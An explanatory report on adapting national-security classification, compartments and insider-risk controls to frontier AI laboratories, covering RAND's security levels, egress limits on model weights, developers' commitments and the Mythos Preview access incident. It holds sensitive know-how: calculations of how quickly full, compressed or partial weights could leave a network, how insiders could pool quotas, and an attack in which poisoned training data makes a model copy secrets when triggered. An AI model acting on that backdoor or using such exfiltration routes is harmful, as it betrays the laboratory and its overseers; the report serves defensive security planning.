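# Adapting national security practice to frontier AI laboratories: compartmentalisation, insider risk and access control

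## Defence security practice and what an AI laboratory has to protect

Defence and intelligence agencies protect secrets by grading information according to the harm its release would cause, vetting the people who handle it, dividing it so that few people see more than a part, controlling the places where it is kept, and watching for staff who misuse their access. Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They now hold information that rival firms and foreign governments want, and security specialists have begun working out which of the agencies' practices a company could use. Most of these companies are American, so the American system is the natural comparison.

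### The defence system

Presidents, more than Congress, have written the American rules on secrecy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order on military information in 1940 and later presidents have also set the rules by executive order, though a separate statute covers nuclear information. The rules in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) were still in force in 2023.

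Classification sorts information by the damage its disclosure would be expected to cause. An official with the authority to classify must be able to identify or describe that damage to national security. Information is Confidential if its release would cause "damage", Secret if it would cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". An official in real doubt picks the lower level or does not classify at all. Classification normally expires after ten years, and after 25 at most, except for a few subjects with longer terms, such as human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

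Obama's order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so an AI company's own discoveries normally fall outside it, however harmful their release might be. The order also bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear link to national security, and from using classification to restrain competition.

A clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that it may give a person classified information. Before seeing any, the person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires that particular information. This applies regardless of rank, so a general with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to see a Top Secret file unrelated to their work.

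For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, which are bodies of information open only to people on a named list. The intelligence version is called sensitive compartmented information. *ICD 703*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines it as classified intelligence about or derived from sources, methods or analytical processes. Special access programmes apply the same idea to other work too, such as weapons projects. Only a handful of senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level are not enough. They must also keep the access list reasonably small and review the programme every year. Compartments are meant to limit the loss when someone betrays the system, since a spy with access to one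 compartment gets little else.

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a telephone conversation about a foreign missile, and an officer writes a report on it. If the report were disclosed, the foreign government would learn which telephone was monitored and stop using it. An official therefore classifies the report as Top Secret and marks it with the reason, the official's name or identifier, and a declassification date. Each portion gets its own marking, because some may be harmless. The report also belongs in a compartment because it reveals a source, and under ODNI's *ICD 710* it carries the compartment's marking as well.

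The paper copy goes into an approved container inside a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for such material. Eurasia Review's *Rules And Statutes Relevant To Safeguarding US Classified Materials* describes further precautions. Inspections and intrusion alarms protect the report where it is stored. If it has to travel, a courier keeps it in their possession at all times, and two layers of wrapping hide the contents and show any tampering. Electronic copies stay on government systems built for classified work. Under a memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026, a committee under the director of the National Security Agency sets minimum requirements for those systems (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cybersecurity principles for US national security systems*).

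An engineer on a missile-defence project now needs the report. Her agency establishes that her job requires classified information before it starts the clearance procedure. Investigators check her background, and the agency decides that she is eligible. Because the report is compartmented, she must also meet the personnel standards in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008). She signs the non-disclosure agreement, takes training on safeguarding classified information and the penalties for failing to do so, and attends the formal briefing that ODNI's *ICS 2008-700-1* (2008) lists as a condition of access, which insiders call being "read in". She can then read the report in the SCIF, but she may not read a file in the next drawer about a different source, even though her clearance covers its level. Her need-to-know ends when she moves to another project, and if she leaves the agency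 she may take nothing classified with her.

Throughout this time she is an insider, meaning someone with authorised access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. The word covers employees and contractors and, by extension, AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, accounts and permissions of their own. An insider-threat programme is the people, rules and tools an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. ODNI's *ICD 700* joins counter-intelligence, the work of finding and frustrating foreign spies, to ordinary security so that the same people can see both a foreign contact known to one office and an odd pattern of document access known to another. The directive defines an insider threat more narrowly, as "personnel" who use their authorised access to do harm, according to the text quoted in IT Law Wiki's *ICD 700 Protection of National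 Intelligence*.

If the engineer gives the report away, the law that applies depends on what she did and for whom. The Congressional Research Service notes that American law has no blanket ban on disclosing classified information. The Espionage Act does not use that term and instead protects "national defense information". Taking classified papers home without authority can bring up to five years in prison, and unlawfully collecting, keeping or passing on defence information up to ten. Passing it to someone she has reason to believe is a foreign agent can bring any term up to life, and in some circumstances death. Agencies can act more quickly by revoking her clearance or suing her for breaking her non-disclosure agreement. Losing her clearance usually ends her career there, and the federal employment appeals board can seldom review the decision. In 2020 the Justice Department won a judgment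 of about $5.2 million against Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents on surveillance, because he had published a book and given speeches without submitting them for review.

The people who keep the secrets are also subject to checks. Under Obama's order, an official who knowingly or negligently classifies information that should be open can face the same kinds of administrative sanction as one who leaks, and staff may challenge a classification without retribution. The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, can inspect each agency's programme on site and reports to the president. Each chamber of Congress also has a security office and procedures for giving its staff access to classified material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

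### What a laboratory holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and whoever has the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, focuses on them because a thief who takes the file avoids almost all the work and expense of producing it. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

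The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice and block than the theft of a document. They are stored on the computers that train the model, in research environments, on the servers that run it for staff and customers, and sometimes on a customer's own premises. Few people need direct access to the weights. Customers and most employees only send the model questions and receive answers, which an interface can allow without letting them copy the weights.

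Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, are harder to pin down, and some fit in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to them. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Insights are found in code, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and the heads of researchers. A small team can keep some to itself, but engineers and infrastructure staff need to know many others to put them to use. Participants in the study's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

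Stolen weights give a thief one working system immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To benefit from an insight, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. Some insights stay valuable for years, but others lose their value within weeks because a competitor discovers them independently or a better method replaces them.

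Code implements many of the insights. It sits in shared repositories and on developers' machines, and engineers across the company need to read and change it. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, which is too much for someone to memorise and take away but far smaller than a weights file.

Training data is kept in bulk storage, and the teams that prepare data and train models need access to it. RAND considered it less promising to guard than weights, because laboratories scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers who can also sell it to others. A laboratory's method of selecting and cleaning the data may be exclusive to it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify that method as an insight.

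When a laboratory uses an unreleased model internally, it has to protect both the weights and the knowledge of what the model can do. Staff in many departments may have good reason to use the model on company servers long before any customer does. Many people can therefore have query access even where few can access the weights file, and anyone who uses the model learns something about how far ahead the laboratory is.

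Plans include research priorities, results that will decide the next training run, purchases of computing power and launch dates. Staff share them in slides, documents and meetings. The people who need them are executives, finance staff and research team leaders. A competitor could profit from them without understanding any of the technical work.

No official grades these assets by expected damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each company to decide which insights are sensitive, and they found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

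### How the people work

AI research grew out of universities, and researchers openly published several of its most valuable techniques. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. That same month, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their behaviour. Laboratories have since become more guarded, but their work still depends on shared code, chat channels and talk between teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the work takes place in homes, co-working spaces and conference venues.

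The workforce changes quickly too. Wells, Woo and Bobrowsky reported in a Wall Street Journal story, carried by Mint, that the leading companies have quickly added thousands of employees and that staff often move between rivals. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Several officials in the Trump administration call employing Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability, but the companies could hardly staff their research without people from abroad.

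OpenAI has responded with the kind of advice an intelligence agency might give its staff. People familiar with its training sessions told the reporters that it asks staff not to wear the company logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners, and that it sends reminders over Slack. Actual cases support the concern, including the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and a recent charge against an OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device.

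### How strong an attacker

How much protection an asset needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system able to stop attackers in that category.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
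|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops these attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 likely stops these attempts |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber services | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 likely stops most |
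| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most |

Besides more money and people, OC4 and OC5 attackers have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and an OC5 team has expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a laboratory that resists one may soon face another. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, the top of its scale, saying only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most attacks.

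A company can set different security levels for different assets. RAND uses the terms weight security level (WSL) for the protection of weights and insight security level (ISL) for the protection of insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that aims for WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to want its weights than its insights.

Insiders are hard to place on a scale that ranks attackers by budget and skill. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a ten-person criminal group, but starts with access that the group would have to break in to get. RAND put both in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The figures in the OC3 row therefore describe only the criminal group. SL3 also does not cover every insider threat, because a foreign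 intelligence service can bribe, blackmail or plant an employee, combining an insider's access with an OC4 or OC5 budget.

These categories rest more on expert judgement than on measurement. For its study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They broadly agreed about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do, because states' best operations rarely become public. They agreed more about insiders, whom most considered a significant source of risk that deserved serious effort.

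### The assumptions behind defence practice

The defence system grew up around a particular kind of secret and a particular kind of employer. It assumes the following:

- Secrets keep their value for years.
- The state vets the staff and punishes those who disclose.
- Staff are mostly citizens with long careers in the service.
- An agency can physically separate secret work from everything else.
- Someone outside the agency oversees what it keeps secret.
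- Every insider is human.

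## Controlling access to model weights

The weights file is the laboratory asset most like a classified document. It is a single identifiable object that few people need to handle, and the harm comes from someone copying it. In the 1970s, computer scientists working for the US Air Force devised rules for protecting classified files. Those rules help to explain the protections RAND proposes for weights and where those protections work less well.

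### Access rules in defence computing

Most office computers use discretionary access control, in which a file's owner decides who else may open it and any program the owner runs has the owner's rights. A careless owner can therefore share a secret file with the wrong person, and a hostile program can copy it into a public folder without the owner noticing. Under mandatory access control, the organisation attaches a label to every user and every file. The operating system then enforces access rules based on these labels, and users cannot override the rules even for files they wrote themselves.

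David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, published the best-known version of these rules in 1973. Call a user, or a program acting for a user, a subject *s*, and a file an object *o*. Each has a label L, which consists of a classification level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another (L₁ ≥ L₂) if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. The model has two main rules:

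- No reading up: *s* may read *o* only if L(*s*) ≥ L(*o*).
- No writing down: *s* may write to *o* only if L(*o*) ≥ L(*s*).

The first rule stops the missile-defence engineer, who has a Top Secret clearance and access to one compartment, from opening a Top Secret file in a different compartment, because her label does not include it. The second rule stops any program running on her behalf while she is logged in at Top Secret from writing to a Secret or unclassified file, so hostile software cannot copy her report to a file that other people could read. Bell and LaPadula kept discretionary permissions as a further condition, which lets a system enforce need-to-know among people with the same label. They also proved that a system will never break the rules if it starts out obeying them and every operation preserves them. The proof covers only the reading and writing that the model describes,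 so it does not cover an engineer who memorises a page.

The ban on writing information down to a lower security level would, if applied strictly, make a commercial chatbot impossible. The server reads the weights, which would have the highest label in the company, and writes an answer to a customer with no clearance. Defence systems face the same problem whenever they release a declassified summary of a secret file. They solve it with a "trusted subject", a program that specialists have examined closely and exempted from the rule. In a laboratory, the trusted subject has to be the software between the weights and everyone else.

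Labels also do little to restrain the administrators who maintain the system. Edward Snowden was an administrator whose job gave him access that ordinary users lacked. The usual defence is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. American forces have long applied it to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

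After Snowden's leaks in June 2013, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), Keith Alexander, said that the agency would extend the two-person rule to system administrators. It would require two people to unlock a server room or move data onto removable media. That August he said the NSA was also cutting its system administrators by about 90 per cent and automating their work. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had introduced two-person controls at its data centres and machine rooms, but had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully deployed the technology for overseeing what they did.

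AI companies have adopted the two-person rule as "quorum-based access", which requires two or more administrators to cooperate on any security-critical task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends this practice, along with least privilege, the rule that each account holds only the permissions its task requires. The brief draws on what the industry body's member companies publish and on talks with their security staff.

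### Applying the rules to weights

RAND's 2024 study turns these principles into a benchmark for each weight security level. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at WSL4 also meets the requirements of all lower levels.

The first step is to reduce the number of copies. At WSL1 a company can keep its weights mainly in ordinary cloud data centres, with best-effort encryption and a log of who accessed the weights. At WSL2 it keeps them only on servers, never on laptops, and either prevents stray copies or searches for them regularly. At WSL3 it keeps them in a few centrally managed locations, on machines not used for less secure work, and researchers can no longer make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, for example when the company opens a data centre.

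Each extra copy of a model's weights raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In both cases, the developer had given copies to outsiders. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had sent them to approved researchers. In 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models.

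The next step is to reduce the number of people with access. WSL2 allows access to the whole relevant development team, and RAND warns that insiders, whom WSL2 does not address, are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. WSL3 allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits its output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

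Better interfaces ease that disagreement, because someone who can use the weights without being able to copy them poses less risk. WSL3 stops even authorised staff from reading the file directly and offers them several ways to work instead:

- A narrow service does one job. For customers, it takes in text and returns text. For researchers adjusting the model, it takes in numerical inputs and returns the model's final results, then takes in corrections to those results and returns the matching corrections to the inputs. The weights stay on the server throughout.
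- A secure server runs any code that a researcher uploads but limits how much data comes back, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour.
- An isolated room lets researchers do what they like with the weights, on machines with no outside connections, provided that no electronic device enters or leaves.

Security staff have to examine a narrow service carefully, since a function that looks harmless can expose the whole weights file. For example, if a researcher can look up one weight by its position, a short script can retrieve them all one by one.

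At WSL3, all permissions also expire, and staff must renew them periodically. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, even in an emergency, and security personnel review sensitive actions before they happen. WSL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. At WSL4, even two employees together need further approval to physically reach the machines.

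Encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing, which first appears at WSL4, decrypts them inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. In RAND's version, the decryption key is generated inside that area and never leaves it. Only code that specialists have audited and signed may run there, and it may output only the model's response. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this measure is valuable. In mid-2024, however, it was not yet ready for production use on the graphics processors that run AI models, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks.

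| Level | Where the weights are | Who can reach them | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Mostly commercial cloud data centres | Staff in relevant roles; access log | No set limit |
| WSL2 | Company-controlled servers only | Relevant development team, using hardware security keys | No set limit; log of all sensitive actions |
| WSL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, by type of access; temporary permissions | Narrow services, a capped output (such as 1% of the weights' size a year) or an isolated room |
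| WSL4 | Physically separate installations with confidential computing | Further approval even for pairs; 24-hour delay on interface changes | Hardware cap on all connections, such as 5% of the weights' size a year |
| WSL5 | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices built for AI models | Nobody alone, whatever their authority | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network, in any form |

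RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. No company could reach WSL5 when RAND published its study, and reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

An egress control is a limit on what data, and how much, may leave a network. It suits weights because they are so large. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up two bytes:

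10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 TB = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

A connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second moves the file in about 4.4 hours, so a thief could start in the evening and finish before staff returned. At one megabit (10⁶ bits) a second, the transfer takes about 185 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice it.

RAND's suggested limits are tighter still. For this model, a limit of 5 per cent a year would be 100 GB, or an average of about 25 kilobits a second. But a thief may not need the whole file. Engineers routinely compress models by rounding each weight to four bits, which in this example cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and the compressed model still performs decently. Many frontier models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, only some of which process any given word, and RAND thinks that as little as a quarter of the weights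 might provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 5% of the full size a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit copy | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |

RAND advises companies to set rate limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. It adds that these limits may stop working altogether if much smaller models become dangerous.

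Insiders can also pool their quotas. RAND suggests that up to 50 approved researchers could each have a monthly output quota of 1 GB. One researcher would need about 42 years to take the four-bit copy in the table, but all 50 together could do it in ten months. A conspiracy that large is unlikely, but an outsider who had taken over their accounts could use the combined quotas without their cooperation.

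Thieves can also use the exceptions made for legitimate transfers as cover. Laboratories move training data, backups and the weights themselves between data centres, and a limit low enough to stop a theft would stop these transfers too, so each needs an exception. Anthropic found that introducing egress controls forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

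Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so WSL3 includes regular searches for unauthorised devices, and WSL4 bans phones and laptops near the machines and requires staff to remove or glue up the USB ports.

Finally, whoever administers the limit can raise it, exempt a destination or switch off the alarm. WSL4 addresses this by moving the limit from software into hardware, such as cables that cannot carry more data. It also sends the monitoring logs over a one-way link to a separate network, where the administrator cannot edit them.

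RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether rate limits are practical. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and severely damaging to it. The WSL4 limit of 100 GB a year gives the sceptics some support, because it covers every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers. It comes to about 3,200 bytes a second, or 800 tokens a second at roughly four bytes a token, which is enough for 16 customers receiving answers at 50 tokens a second each. Compressing the text would fit several times as much within the limit, and the company could build many installations with a limit on each, but every installation would hold another copy of the weights to protect. RAND offers the 5 per cent figure only as an example and says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

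### What developers have committed to

Most of what outsiders know about how far companies follow this advice comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which the company has revised several times, bases the protection of each model on what the model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic described the controls it planned for the policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Employees would lose permanent high-level access to weights. To get temporary access, they would need to give a reason, respond to a prompt on a hardware security device and obtain a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights, and security staff would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

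Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this was a precaution, because the company had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and a block on unapproved software. It called its egress controls "preliminary", and its announcement did not give the rate of outbound data it allowed or the number of people with access to the weights.

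The standard was meant mainly for attackers outside governments, and it did not cover some insiders. A revision that took effect on 14 May 2025 excluded both "sophisticated" and "state-compromised" insiders, whereas Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and these are the people best placed to steal them. Two-person authorisation still obstructs them, and Anthropic said that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But Anthropic did not commit to stopping them under ASL-3, so the standard does not match the protection of RAND's WSL3, which should be able to stop insiders.

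Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now publishes both roadmaps with detailed safety goals and "Risk Reports" on its deployed models. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of those reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists access controls, egress controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme among the measures the company relies on, but gives no figures for any of them. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, requires extra security during development for any model that has reached the "Critical" capability level, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The February 2025 version of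 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending protection in line with SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate a research team's work. These recommendations concern future models and do not show what protection Google has in place.

There is little independent evidence against which to check these statements. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but it relies on public information. It credits Anthropic with some measures that RAND reserves for SL4, such as blocking unapproved software. Anthropic's egress limits fall short of that level because they operate in the network rather than in hardware. The essay also lists several lapses. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally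 exposed details of an unreleased model and the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. None of these incidents involved stolen weights, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the companies protect their weights.

### Working with weights and using models

Defence secrecy rules work best when most people never need the secret, but AI researchers run, modify and inspect model weights every day. RAND acknowledges that many of the researchers' existing methods would not meet WSL3. These methods include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works. The software is designed for full access to the weights.

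A limit on output can quickly become a problem for researchers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, each of which passes on 12,288 numbers for every token. At two bytes a number, saving all of them would take about 2.4 MB per token, so a monthly quota of 1 GB would run out after about 420 tokens, roughly a page of text. The researcher could instead analyse the numbers inside the secure environment and take out only the results. This works well when the researcher knows in advance what to measure, but less well for exploratory work. The isolated room allows free exploration, but it costs more and is hard to provide for a large staff. AI agents that run experiments need their own permissions, which gives the company more accounts to control. Limits on data also can't stop a researcher from remembering a training method short enough to fit in a sentence.

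Access to a running model is a different problem, because someone can misuse the model without taking the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. According to Tech Brew (2026), more than 40 organisations received access, and they were to use the model only for cyber defence. Members of a private Discord group told Bloomberg that they had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the programme. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic.

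The group, which collects information about unreleased models, was still using Mythos Preview regularly when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. It supplied screenshots and a live demonstration as proof, according to The Next Web. Its members apparently did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access reached beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's systems.

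Nobody reported that the group had taken any weights, and measures against copying them would have made no difference. A few people chatting with a model produce very little data, and it looks like ordinary use. RAND's study mostly excludes the misuse of legitimate access, but some of its measures would help. WSL3 requires suppliers whose staff can reach sensitive material to be as secure as the laboratory itself. It also calls for automated checks for unusual patterns of use, by one account over time and across many accounts at once.

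Those checks would also help against distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. The copy gains some of the original's abilities without anyone stealing the weights. Most of RAND's experts agreed that nobody yet knew how well such attacks on frontier models would work. A laboratory that wants to limit them has to control who can use the model and how much, which for a commercial product means restricting its own customers.

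## Dividing research knowledge into compartments

Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because the file is huge, but they do little to protect an algorithmic insight that a researcher can explain in conversation. Defence agencies rely on compartments to protect secrets like these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the main principle of their scheme for protecting insights, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed that compartments are essential.

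### Why insights are hard to contain

When a team finds a better way to train models, that knowledge exists in the code, a design document, a chat thread and the memories of the people who worked on it. A thief needs only one of these, so locking the code repository achieves little if the whole company can read the chat thread. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' insight security levels set requirements for the whole organisation rather than a particular control for each type of insight. These requirements are in addition to suitable protection for the weights, since a thief who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it.

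Six properties can help a company decide which insights to protect. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks. Transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would gain from it.

| Property | Question to ask | Greatest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it contain? | One person can memorise it |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | Researchers, engineers and contractors all use it |
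| Medium | Where does it exist? | In code, documents, slides and memory at once |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | The model's answers or speed give it away |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | A thief can apply it to almost any model |
| Shelf life | How soon will others discover or surpass it? | It stays valuable for years |

Internal secrecy cannot protect what outsiders can observe in a released product. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons through a problem before answering, competitors know that the approach works, and the company can protect only the details of how it trained the model. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product, so outsiders can learn of it only from the company's staff or systems.

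### How attackers could obtain them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their scheme on the judgement of 20 experts and a literature search. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely in their own time. The experts worked through a list of attack vectors, which are techniques such as stealing a password or bribing an employee. For each one, they judged whether attackers at each of the five levels of operational capacity could use it and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, compared the attackers' scores with the defenders', and adjusted the draft security levels where the protection seemed too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

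The final list has 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six new ones are:

- Former employees pass on what they know.
- Someone draws secrets out of an employee in an apparently innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation.
- Someone watches or listens to a workplace from outside.
- Someone plants a camera or microphone inside it.
- Someone reads an employee's screen over their shoulder.
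- An attacker tampers with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place when it meets a particular trigger.

Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing a model's weights, a file of several terabytes, but a camera pointed at a whiteboard can capture a diagram of the model's design.

AI researchers are particularly vulnerable to elicitation because they are used to discussing methods with strangers at conferences and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A question about why a team gave up on an idea sounds like ordinary professional curiosity, and the researcher who answers it may never realise that she has given anything away. Yet her answer can save a rival months of failed experiments.

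Spies have long listened in on rooms. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence did not find until 1952. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of vibrating objects such as a crisp packet. Prosecutors say that an engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room at OpenAI, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV in November 2026. If the charges are true, AI companies face at least the older of these two methods.

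The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, which means obtaining secrets by recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people. They also thought that even an amateur could use exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deceptive emails and phone calls, or tampered open-source software. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend fixing basic weaknesses before exotic ones.

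The scores are expert opinions about what attackers could do. They do not measure how often attackers succeed or which methods they use most. The panel also came mainly from security, with four participants with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. Its findings on methods of theft are therefore more persuasive than any judgement about how researchers would cope with the defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but it does not contain them, so readers cannot check how closely the experts agreed on a particular method.

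### One request at every security level

Compartments limit the loss from a single breach and reduce the number of people who know all of a company's most sensitive techniques. Each company has to decide where to draw the boundaries. It might separate model design from data processing, current products from future research, or general methods from those relevant to dangerous capabilities.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an imaginary company. Its training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of capability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which training data to collect next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, but doesn't need the recipe itself.

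In a company with almost no security, she asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker can now get it from any of those people's accounts, and nobody can later find out how many copies exist.

At ISL1, the company encrypts its messages, keeps documents in central storage and requires more than a password to log in. Dr Chen can open the training team's repository and read the full recipe, as can every other employee. An attacker who takes over any one account can therefore read every team's work.

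ISL2 introduces need-to-know as an informal habit. The training team's repository is no longer open to everyone, so Dr Chen requests information through her manager, who asks the head of the training team. He sends only a summary of how the data mix affects efficiency. An attacker who takes over her account gets her own team's material and that summary. The arrangement takes little effort, but it relies on managers' judgement, and a helpful colleague could still send her the whole document.

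Formal compartments begin at ISL3. The company gives each one a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, such as ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for Dr Chen's. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement specific to their compartment, and the company's login system admits only people on the compartment's list. Sensitive files carry labels, which the operating system uses to block actions such as copying a file to an outside cloud service. The company also treats the list that matches codewords to projects as sensitive.

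Dr Chen now never sees an ALPINE document. The person responsible for the compartment asks one of its members to write a sanitised summary, and the company sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. Because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before, the monitoring system raises an alert. This alert is harmless, but an insider who asked one team after another for material would leave an obvious trail.

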